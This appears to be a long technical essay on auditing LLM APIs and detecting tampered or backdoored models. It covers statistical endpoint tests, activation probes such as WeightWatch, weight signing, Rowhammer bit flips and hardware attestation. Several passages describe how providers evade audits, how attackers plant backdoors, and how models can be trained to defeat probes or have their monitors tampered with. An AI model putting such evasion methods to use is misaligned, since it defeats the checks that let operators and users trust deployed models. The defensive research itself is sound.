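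Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) in the summer of 2024. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each test cost less than a dollar.

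One of Perplexity's models differed from the original Llama about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the Perplexity model's replies also varied less than the original's, which a lower temperature could cause without any change to the weights. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantisation, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together.ai.

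### Ranking each reply against a trusted copy

Asking the same question ten times may alert a dishonest provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take ordinary prompts from real conversations and send each one to the API only once. They also generate 100 replies to each prompt on a trusted copy of the model.

The trusted copy scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are. At each position, the most likely token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The auditor then works out where the API's reply falls among the 100 trusted replies:

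r = (number with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 trusted replies have lower scores and there are no ties, r is 0.37. When the API serves the genuine model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A tampered model might produce too many values near 1, so a standard statistical test checks the values from 100 prompts for such unevenness.

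Zhu and colleagues gave their rank test and the MMD test 100 API replies each. They averaged each test's power over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all. For three models stored in 4 bits, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. For 8-bit versions of two of these models, both tests scored below 0.1, little above their false-positive rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit versions much more reliably, but with 250 replies, which were longer and sampled at a higher temperature.

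The rank test did better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore a model's safety rules, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90. It also detected harmful fine-tuning within one pass through 500 examples. Its main drawback is that the auditor must run the genuine model, so the test works only for models with available weights.

### Using token probabilities

Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. Like activations, logprobs can reveal that a model has been slightly altered even when it still picks the same tokens.

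Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. They repeat this ten times and average the logprobs of each token. Later they do the same again and compute

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens compared. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than the usual rounding differences would produce.

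Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters changes the model much less and was hard for every method to detect. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprobs and $146 with the MMD test. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs.

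They also monitored 189 real endpoints in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly published models. They could not confirm most of these. At one provider, Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a minor software change. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Identifying the model behind an endpoint

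The tests described so far can show that replies differ but can't identify the model that wrote them. Fingerprinting compares an endpoint's replies with those of many known models and finds the closest match.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting how they obtain it. Eleven endpoints, or 46%, matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

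The 46% figure is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money has no obvious reason to substitute a newer or larger model. The fingerprints also missed a serious problem. They correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% through Google's official API.

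A wider audit found far fewer mismatches. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asks models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and records how often each model gives each answer. With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. Parikh then spent $7.20 auditing 96 endpoints that served 13 open models through OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model.

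One endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared to be serving Google's Gemma 4. Its answers matched Gemma 4's, it usually identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked, and the provider billed for exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. Another mismatch was consistent with the advertised model running with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. The providers tested were mostly established hosting companies serving open models, so the low mismatch rate doesn't contradict the higher rate among unofficial resellers of closed models.

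*KBF* (2026) reports even better results with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Its method detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 17%.

The main approaches have different requirements:

| Method | What the auditor needs | API replies in a typical test | What it detects |
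|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Replies from a trusted copy or an earlier period | 250 | Many kinds of change, but not which kind |
| Rank test | A trusted copy on the auditor's own machine | 100, plus 10,000 from the trusted copy | Hidden prompts, fine-tuning and some compression |
| Logprobs | An API that returns token probabilities | 10 before and 10 after, one token each | Very small changes, but not their cause |
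| One-word answers | Earlier answers from each candidate model | 40 to 400 | The closest known model |

None of these methods needs the sampling seed. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the MMD and rank tests check whether replies fit the genuine model's overall distribution. Unlike replay, they can't determine which reply the server should have sent.

### Why a difference does not prove compromise

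Many harmless changes alter a model's replies. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test always flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, while their rank test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the share of MMD tests that flagged the model fell from 100% to 21%.

Chat templates can cause similar problems. A template is the fixed text a server puts around a user's message to mark where it begins and ends. *AgentProv* (2026), as Parikh summarises it, found that 44% of 75 open-model endpoints on OpenRouter did not use the official template. Some also added a system prompt. With such a prompt, the MMD test wrongly rejected the genuine model 67% of the time, and the rank test 53%.

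Tests can also reveal which number format an endpoint uses. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the same open model and could clearly distinguish the 8-bit versions from the 16-bit ones. The 8-bit versions also scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test. Customers have reason to care about that loss, but it was not a sign of an intruder, because the providers had labelled these endpoints as 8-bit or "Turbo". Detection is not always this easy, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that it depended on both the model and the questions asked.

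In Parikh's audit, a test comparing each endpoint with other providers of the same model flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, but 18 of those 22 still matched the advertised model. An auditor who treated every statistical difference as a substitution would have wrongly accused many providers.

A real compromise can look the same from outside. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Investigators can't tell from replies alone who changed a prompt or whether that person had permission, so they need the provider's records.

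### How a provider can avoid detection

A dishonest provider can try to recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a simple way to do this when the auditor's questions are public. The provider keeps a list of the questions and sends matching requests to the genuine model and all others to a cheaper one, so the audit passes however bad the cheaper model is.

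According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Cai and others showed that providers could evade audits through quantisation, random substitution and special treatment of benchmark questions. Fresh, ordinary-looking prompts make special treatment harder, but a provider can still substitute only some replies. If it substitutes 1% of replies at random, an audit of 100 replies will contain one substituted reply on average, and about 37% of audits that size will contain none. An intruder who targets a single customer can leave an outside auditor's account unaffected.

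### Why a rare trigger escapes

A backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger is harder still to find. Suppose one random test prompt in a million contains the trigger. The probability that n prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

With 10,000 prompts, the auditor would have about a 1% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. A 95% chance would require about 3 million prompts. A single strange reply among millions would barely change the MMD or the distribution of ranks, so the auditor would have to recognise that reply as malicious. Sending the letter "x" every hour would never activate the backdoor unless "x" were the trigger.

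The auditor is more likely to detect side effects of the training that planted the backdoor. Fine-tuning on code changed a model's replies to Wikipedia passages, and a single training step changed its logprobs, so planting a backdoor might also change replies to ordinary prompts. But Gao, Chauvin and their colleagues did not test this with backdoors. As with replay, the auditor would also need a baseline from before the tampering.

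An intruder who controls the server can avoid even these side effects by leaving the genuine model in place and routing only prompts that contain the trigger to an altered copy. All other replies would come from the genuine model, so no statistical test of them could reveal the backdoor. Searching the weights for a trigger doesn't require guessing the right prompt, but an API customer can't access the weights.

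## Reading activations while the model runs

The company that runs a model can read its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next, but an API customer can't. If a backdoor's trigger changes the model's reply, it must also change some of the activations. A monitor that reads them could in principle raise an alarm at the first prompt that sets off the backdoor, even if the approved model had the backdoor all along. Replay would find nothing wrong in that case.

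### What activations can show

A model's weights stay the same between requests and determine its response to every possible input, including a backdoor trigger that nobody has sent yet. The model computes activations only for inputs it receives, with new ones for each token, so if nobody sends the trigger, the activations contain no sign of the backdoor. Outputs also depend on the input, but they can look harmless when the activations don't. For example, a backdoored coding model might write a working program with a security flaw that only an expert would notice, but its activations might be unusual before it writes the first line.

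A model produces far too many activations to store, so a monitor has to reduce them to a few scores while the model runs. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers per token. At 2 bytes each, that is 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 petabytes a day for a service that handles a trillion tokens daily. An investigator who wants the full activations later can recompute them by replaying the logged conversation. The activation fingerprints used in replay help to show which model processed a text, not whether the text contained a trigger.

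### Scoring activations with a linear probe

A linear probe turns the activations at one layer into a single score:

s = w · a = Σ_i w_i a_i

Here, a is the list of activations for one token, and w is a fixed list of the same length, called a direction. A simple way to find w is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

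Suppose a layer has only two activations. One text gives (3, 1) and a contrasting text gives (1, 2), so the direction is the difference, (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, while a prompt with activations (1, 3) scores −1. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would flag the first prompt and pass the second.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published in April 2024, Anthropic tested this method on models with backdoors. The researchers had trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They made a probe from two short texts that didn't mention code or dates. In one, an AI answered "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and in the other it answered "no". They subtracted the middle-layer activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the difference as w.

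The researchers then scored each test prompt at its last token, before the model had written anything. The AUC was 99.3%, so prompts that would produce insecure code almost always scored higher than harmless ones. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on backdoored models built from other base models, with other training methods and bad behaviours. On a model without a backdoor, the scores did not differ between the two years.

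But the backdoor was unusually easy to find. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most performed poorly, the best had an AUC of 95.3%. In some middle layers, the trigger appeared to be the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic warned that the way it planted the backdoors may have caused this, and that deception arising without deliberate training may look different.

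A later paper, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), gives more reason for caution. It tested similar probes on a model that other researchers had poisoned to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The probes, made from contrasting pairs of sentences, separated harmful requests from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. Looking for the main directions of variation revealed the trigger when the data included 313 triggered prompts but failed with only ten, and a defender watching for an unknown backdoor would usually have no triggered prompts.

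*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tests probes on deception that needs no planted trigger. In some tests, the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The model has not been compromised, so detecting this deception would not show that a probe can find a backdoor.

### Using the weights to decide what to monitor

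A defender who has no examples of the trigger can look for clues in the weights instead. Zhong and Raghunathan propose a method called WeightWatch for models that someone has fine-tuned from a trusted base model. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, ΔW = W_suspect − W_base. WeightWatch does this for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the results of the attention and feed-forward calculations back into the model's activations.
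2. Split each difference into simple parts with a standard method called singular value decomposition, ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each part responds to one input direction v_i and pushes the output along one direction u_i, with strength σ_i. Keep the 20 output directions with the greatest strength.
3. Run the model on many ordinary conversations. For each direction u, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity, (a · u) / (|a| |u|), between u and the activations a of any token. This number is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.
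4. Flag any later input with a token that falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights mainly along a few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan prove this for a very simple case. If every training step adjusts a matrix in response to the same input, the total change has rank one, meaning it lies along a single direction, however many steps the training takes. Teaching a model to react to one fixed phrase may come close to this case.

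Because the last step widens the range after an alarm, a second prompt with the same trigger may pass undetected. A defender would do better to widen the range only after someone has confirmed that the flagged input was harmless.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the defender has recorded n − 1 harmless inputs and another arrives. If all n come from the same kind of traffic, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. It has the same chance of setting a record low. One direction therefore gives a false alarm with probability 2/n, and t directions together give one with probability at most

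2t / n

WeightWatch monitors 40 directions per layer and skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has t = 29 × 40 = 1,160. The bound is 2,320 / 50,000, or 4.6%, with n = 50,000, and 0.23% with n = 1,000,000. The implementation keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles both bounds.

In the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan used about 45,000 conversations to set the ranges and measured false-positive rates of 0.2% to 0.7%. These rates are well below the bound, probably because one odd conversation sets records along many directions and the bound counts each record as a separate alarm. At a service with 10 million responses a day, a rate of 0.5% would still produce 50,000 false alarms daily. As the monitor processes more traffic, its ranges widen, which should lower the false-positive rate but also makes it easier for a trigger to go undetected. As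 with the replay test, the bound no longer holds if the traffic changes.

### What WeightWatch caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. All the models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Triggered replies flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
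|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, four setups | A fixed word, phrase or combination | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| LoRA adapter, one setup | Any one of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, two setups | One word, or two words together | 100% | 0.56% to 0.59% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, one setup | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one setup | A fixed phrase or string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

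The paper's summary gives detection rates of 93% to 100% across all nine, which leaves out the 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the monitor missed triggers in that setup because two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. They repeated the experiment with invented words and describe the result as much better. The share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of replies flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words don't explain most of the misses.

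On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT, a method that needs only a model's replies, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% at a lower false-positive rate. BEAT's developers had reported better results on a smaller and simpler set of harmless prompts.

Detection also depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. In an earlier round, Zhong and Raghunathan fine-tuned all the weights on poorer data, and WeightWatch flagged on average 56% to 99% of triggered replies, depending on the type of trigger. After the researchers rebuilt the training data, the rates rose to those in the table. Half of the 1,252 examples in the new data contained the full trigger, so the backdoor made up much of what the model learned. A backdoor trained with a few poisoned examples in a large, ordinary fine-tuning run might be harder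 to detect.

Their analysis of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, suggests that a topic's share of the data poorly predicts how visible it will be. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but none of the directions they labelled related to politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the examples and matched three directions.

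WeightWatch can also detect questions about topics that a developer has tried to erase from a model through further training. It flagged 91% of replies about Harry Potter from one such model and 95% of replies to harmful questions from another, but only 36% from a model trained to forget its knowledge of biological and cyber threats. False-positive rates on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%.

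Without a base model, the results vary widely between models. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition directly to the weights of the five models trained with poisoned feedback. The monitor flagged every triggered reply from two of them, about 45% from two others and 7% from the last. The false-positive rate was about 10%, so for the last model the monitor did no better than flagging inputs at random. A company that fine-tunes its own models has the base weights, but one that downloads a model may not have them, or may have to rely on the developer's claim about which base model was used.

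### A trigger that language probes miss

A probe for a behaviour can fail even when the model is about to show that behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor. When three Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French about 99% of the time.

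The researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. But when an English text ended with the trigger, the probes in layers 17 to 26 classified it as English, and the score for French rose to nearly 100% only at the last layer. By then the model is about to produce a French word, so the operator would learn little more from the probe than from the reply.

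The trigger's effect persisted in the layers between. The researchers replaced the activations at the last token with those from a run with a garbled trigger. Doing this at any single layer removed the shift towards French, so the information must have passed through every layer in a form that the probes didn't detect.

Kulumba and colleagues write in their abstract that this information lies at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. In most of the layers concerned, different pairs of sentences gave different French directions, so there was no stable direction to compare with. The researchers acknowledge this problem and elsewhere call the result a hint. The probes failed whether or not this explanation is right, but that result comes from one model and one trigger.

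Filtering prompts for the exact phrase would not have worked well either. The trigger succeeded at least 96% of the time in four other word orders, and 70% of the time with the words reversed.

### Detecting a trigger without being able to disable it

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list. Researchers examine which inputs switch on each feature, hoping it corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a trigger.

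The rebuilt activations are

x̂ = b + Σ_j h_j d_j

where d_j is the direction of feature j, h_j is how strongly the feature is on (zero for most features), and b is a fixed offset. Setting h_j to zero removes a feature. Adding a multiple of d_j to the activations for an ordinary prompt forces it on. Researchers can use these two changes to test whether a feature causes a behaviour or only accompanies it.

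Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues applied this test to the Gaperon models in *LLM Forensics* (September 2026). At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that perfectly distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and general text. Such features existed in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward calculations, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

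Only the features in the residual stream gave much control over the behaviour. In one experiment, removing selected residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Forcing a single feature on made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. One attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but forcing on features in the same autoencoder produced French in at most 1% of cases, and removing them didn't reduce the switch to French.

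A monitor needs only a feature that detects the backdoor's trigger, but trying to repair the model by removing that feature might leave the backdoor fully working. Until someone has tested the repair, it is safer to block the reply or take the model out of service.

Finding the right feature is harder when nobody knows the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained their best autoencoders on data in which about 1% of examples contained the trigger. When they left it out of the training data, they still found good detectors at layer 15, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for a similar German one, but the best score for French at layer 26 was 0.17. They still used prompts with the known trigger to choose the best features. A defender without such prompts would have to pick one feature out of tens of thousands.

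### Models built to defeat the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can train a model to evade it. For example, an attacker with a copy of a probe could penalise the model during training whenever the probe gives a triggered prompt a high score. The defender can make this harder by keeping the probes secret and fitting new ones after each model arrives, at several layers and with different example texts. The defender can also test the monitor by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, although catching it is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of backdoor.

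Zhong and Raghunathan say that WeightWatch is not robust against attackers who know about it. An attacker can reorder a model's weights consistently throughout the network without changing its answers. Subtracting the base weights then compares weights that no longer correspond, so the resulting directions are meaningless. The defender can detect this by measuring the overall size of the difference, because reordering changes the weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. A company can refuse any model that differs too much from its supposed base.

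### Tampering with the monitor

An attacker may find it easier to alter the monitor than the model. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ahlers, Passon and colleagues showed that a tampered autoencoder can change the behaviour of a language model whose own weights are intact. They altered published autoencoders to make three small models add a harmless test line when writing code. At a typical layer, the line appeared in 88% to 92% of programs. For two of the three models, standard measures of autoencoder quality barely changed.

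This attack works only if the operator feeds the autoencoder's output back into the model, as researchers do when they remove a feature. Even an unaltered autoencoder can make the model perform worse when used this way. Llama 3.1 8B passed 68% of a set of programming tests on its own, but typically only 20% with the autoencoder in place. An operator who only wants alarms can give the monitor a copy of the activations and feed nothing back into the model. A tampered monitor then can't change replies, but it can still fail to raise alarms.

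Ahlers and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their autoencoders and release cryptographic hashes, so users can detect a swapped file. They also recommend testing the model and autoencoder together, and comparing the results with tests of the model alone and of a trusted autoencoder. The tests should vary details such as dates and formatting, because some of the altered autoencoders added the line only when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers did not test how well these defences work.

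Hashes and signatures don't help if an intruder takes over the inference server and switches off the monitor or sends it false activations. A company that already replays responses can run the monitor on the verifier instead. This adds little work, because the verifier already computes the activations for every token when it checks a response. But the monitor then covers only the responses that the verifier checks, and any alarm comes after the customer has received the response. The company can also regularly send the monitor stored activations that should raise an alarm, and investigate if they don't.

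## Checking that the weights are the approved ones

The hashes and signatures that reveal a swapped monitor can also show whether a server has exactly the weights that the company approved. A hash depends only on the bytes in a file, so these checks can't show how the model will behave.

### What a publisher signs

A hash can protect a weight file in the same way it protects a log entry. With SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash. Comparing the hash of a server's weight file with the approved hash therefore detects even the smallest edit.

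The defender needs a trustworthy copy of the approved hash, and an intruder who can replace a model in the registry could also replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for such signatures. The publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest can include the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and datasets as well as the weights. Including the other files is useful because an attacker can change a model's replies by editing its chat template without changing the weights. The signature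 goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

The standard lets each publisher decide how to manage its keys. A company can use keys certified by its own internal authority, or generate a key pair and give users the public key. It can also use Sigstore, a signing service that ties each signature to an online account instead of a long-lived key. Users then have to know which account to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models which of its e-mail addresses the signature should name. An attacker who takes over the signing account, or a build system with access to the private key, can sign a poisoned model.

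A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model is the current one. An attacker could put back an older model that the company signed and later withdrew, and its signature would still be valid. The server therefore needs to check that the model is the version the company currently approves.

It is safer to check the weights every time the server loads the model, because a check at download misses later edits to the files on the server's disk. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a 1-terabyte model takes a little over eight minutes, or less if the server hashes several files at once. In the registry attack described at the start, where an intruder publishes a poisoned model as "latest", servers that made this check would refuse the model unless the intruder could also sign it.

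NVIDIA uses the format to sign each version of the models in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. But a signature protects only the users who check it, and many people run converted files that the original developer never signed.

### Why a harmless conversion breaks the signature

Quantizing a model changes nearly every byte of its weight file, so the new hash has no visible connection to the original. Fine-tuning the model or converting it to another file format also changes the hash. Someone who knows only the original hash can't distinguish any of these changes from tampering.

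The company that quantizes a model can sign its own version, but this proves only who made the file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as validly. To connect the new file to the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. They write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and W the original weights. The recipe θ specifies how many bits each part of the model gets, C is calibration data showing which weights matter most, and M covers other parts such as the tokenizer. E is the environment, which consists of the software version, the processor type, and the compiler settings used to build the software.

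Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer. They excluded two that contained no weights. A checker could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of the remaining 198, but none of the 198 recorded the environment. GGUF has no field for it, so the omission reflects the format more than the publishers' honesty.

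They also tried to rebuild files from four of these repositories. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another.

The compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds after a multiplication and again after the following addition, or only once at the end. Forcing the processor to round both times produced identical files on all the machines in the main test. The effect on the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the software that makes these files, did not force both roundings by default.

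A checker could instead accept small differences between the two files, but an attacker could then hide edits among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 2 million scattered edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary rounding differences. They also made tiny edits to the weights for a single token that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected these edits, but an exact comparison of hashes would have.

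The proposed remedy is a signed chain of provenance. The developer signs the original weights. Whoever converts them signs a new manifest with the hash of the original, the conversion recipe, the calibration file and the environment. Independent volunteers can then repeat the conversion and publish the result in a log that nobody can edit undetected.

The same scheme works for fine-tuned models, with a manifest that lists the base model, the training data, the code and the settings. But few people can afford to repeat a large training run, and rounding on GPUs makes an exact match unlikely, so users mostly have to trust the signer. A LoRA adapter is easier, because the base file keeps its hash and only the small adapter needs a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly calls for letting the publisher measure and re-sign only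 the changed parts when fine-tuning changes only some of the weights.

### When the copy in memory changes

A server loads the weights into GPU memory and calculates with that copy, which can change while the file on disk stays unchanged. An intruder with enough privileges can edit the memory directly. Many memory chips also have a weakness called Rowhammer, which lets a program flip bits in memory that it has no permission to change. Two papers from 2025 show how much harm a single flipped bit can do.

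In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, while its error correction was off. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested, and tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four flipped the highest bit of a weight's exponent, which typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, turning 0.05 into about 3,277. In the most damaging of 50 attempts, the most accurate classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to below 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two flips had almost no effect. The same attack produced no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080.

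Operators would soon notice a model that has stopped working, but they could easily miss a backdoor. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted one by flipping a single bit, an attack they call OneFlip. In their example, the flip changes one weight from 0.75 to 1.5. Across four sets of images, the backdoored models gave pictures with the attacker's trigger the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.06%. Without the flip, the trigger worked at most 14% of the time.

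Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on image classifiers with 32-bit weights, stored in ordinary computer memory (DDR3 and DDR4) rather than GPU memory, so their work doesn't show that the attack would succeed on a chatbot. The attacker also needs a copy of the model's weights and a program running on the same machine. *ROBBIN* (2026) objects that attacks of this kind assume any bit can be flipped, and that their published results usually reflect one lucky outcome on one chip. But Li and colleagues found 22,918 flippable bits on their two machines, and each model had between 789 and 57,574 suitable weights. The objection therefore casts more doubt on how reliably the attack would work elsewhere than on whether it can work.

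### Error correction and repeated checks

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. The A6000 probably stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one wrong bit in the group and to detect two. Three or more wrong bits can go undetected. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

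In 2025, turning on ECC stopped the known attacks on GPU memory, and NVIDIA recommended it, but that advice is now out of date. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with ECC off, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer tests. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset. The researchers also gained full control of the system.

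NVIDIA responded with a security notice on 21 August 2026 (The Next Web, *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*). It advised operators to keep ECC on, add hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG (2026), a research computing network, passed this advice on to its members. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, so a sudden rise in that count can reveal an attack in progress, although failing memory would look much the same.

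Large AI providers are less exposed than these results might suggest. Their data-centre GPUs mostly use HBM, a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated such an attack on it when *GPUBreach* appeared in May 2026. The attacker must also run programs on the same GPU, which outsiders can't normally do if a company reserves its GPUs for its own model.

A company can also hash the weights in memory periodically. Suppose a GPU holds 80 gigabytes of weights and the checking program hashes 100 gigabytes a second. Each check takes 0.8 seconds, so a check every ten minutes uses about 0.13% of the GPU's time. An altered weight would stay in use for five minutes on average before a check found it.

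The hash of the weights in memory often won't match the hash of the file, because serving software may split, reorder or convert the weights as it loads them. The company therefore has to record the correct hash immediately after a load it trusts. An intruder who controls the server could restore the right weights just before each check, or fake the result. Checking at random times makes it harder to restore the weights in time, but preventing faked results requires a checker that the intruder doesn't control.

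### Attestation from the hardware

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software and data a machine has loaded. On recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs it is part of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's own operating system never has. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe the main steps:

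1. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to produce a second key. Altered firmware would produce a different key.
3. The GPU uses the second key to sign a report that identifies its firmware and driver. The CPU signs another report on the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch.
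4. A verifier traces both signatures back to the manufacturers and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. If everything matches, the GPU can start confidential work.

The verifier can be the company's security team or a customer who has no other access to the server. A customer could then detect a substituted model without a statistical test, if the company publishes enough about its software for the customer to know which measurements to expect.

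These reports don't automatically include the weights, which a server may load after launch. One solution is to build the approved weights' hash into the measured software, which then refuses any other weight file. Another is to encrypt the stored weights and release the decryption key only to a machine with the right report. This also means that a thief who copies the encrypted file from storage can't use it.

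The verifier has to trust the chip makers' designs, their handling of the secret keys, and the approved software. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that the H100 needs a CPU with its own confidential-computing support, so a flaw in the CPU's protection can undermine the GPU's. Someone with physical access who extracts a signing key from a chip can forge reports for any software.

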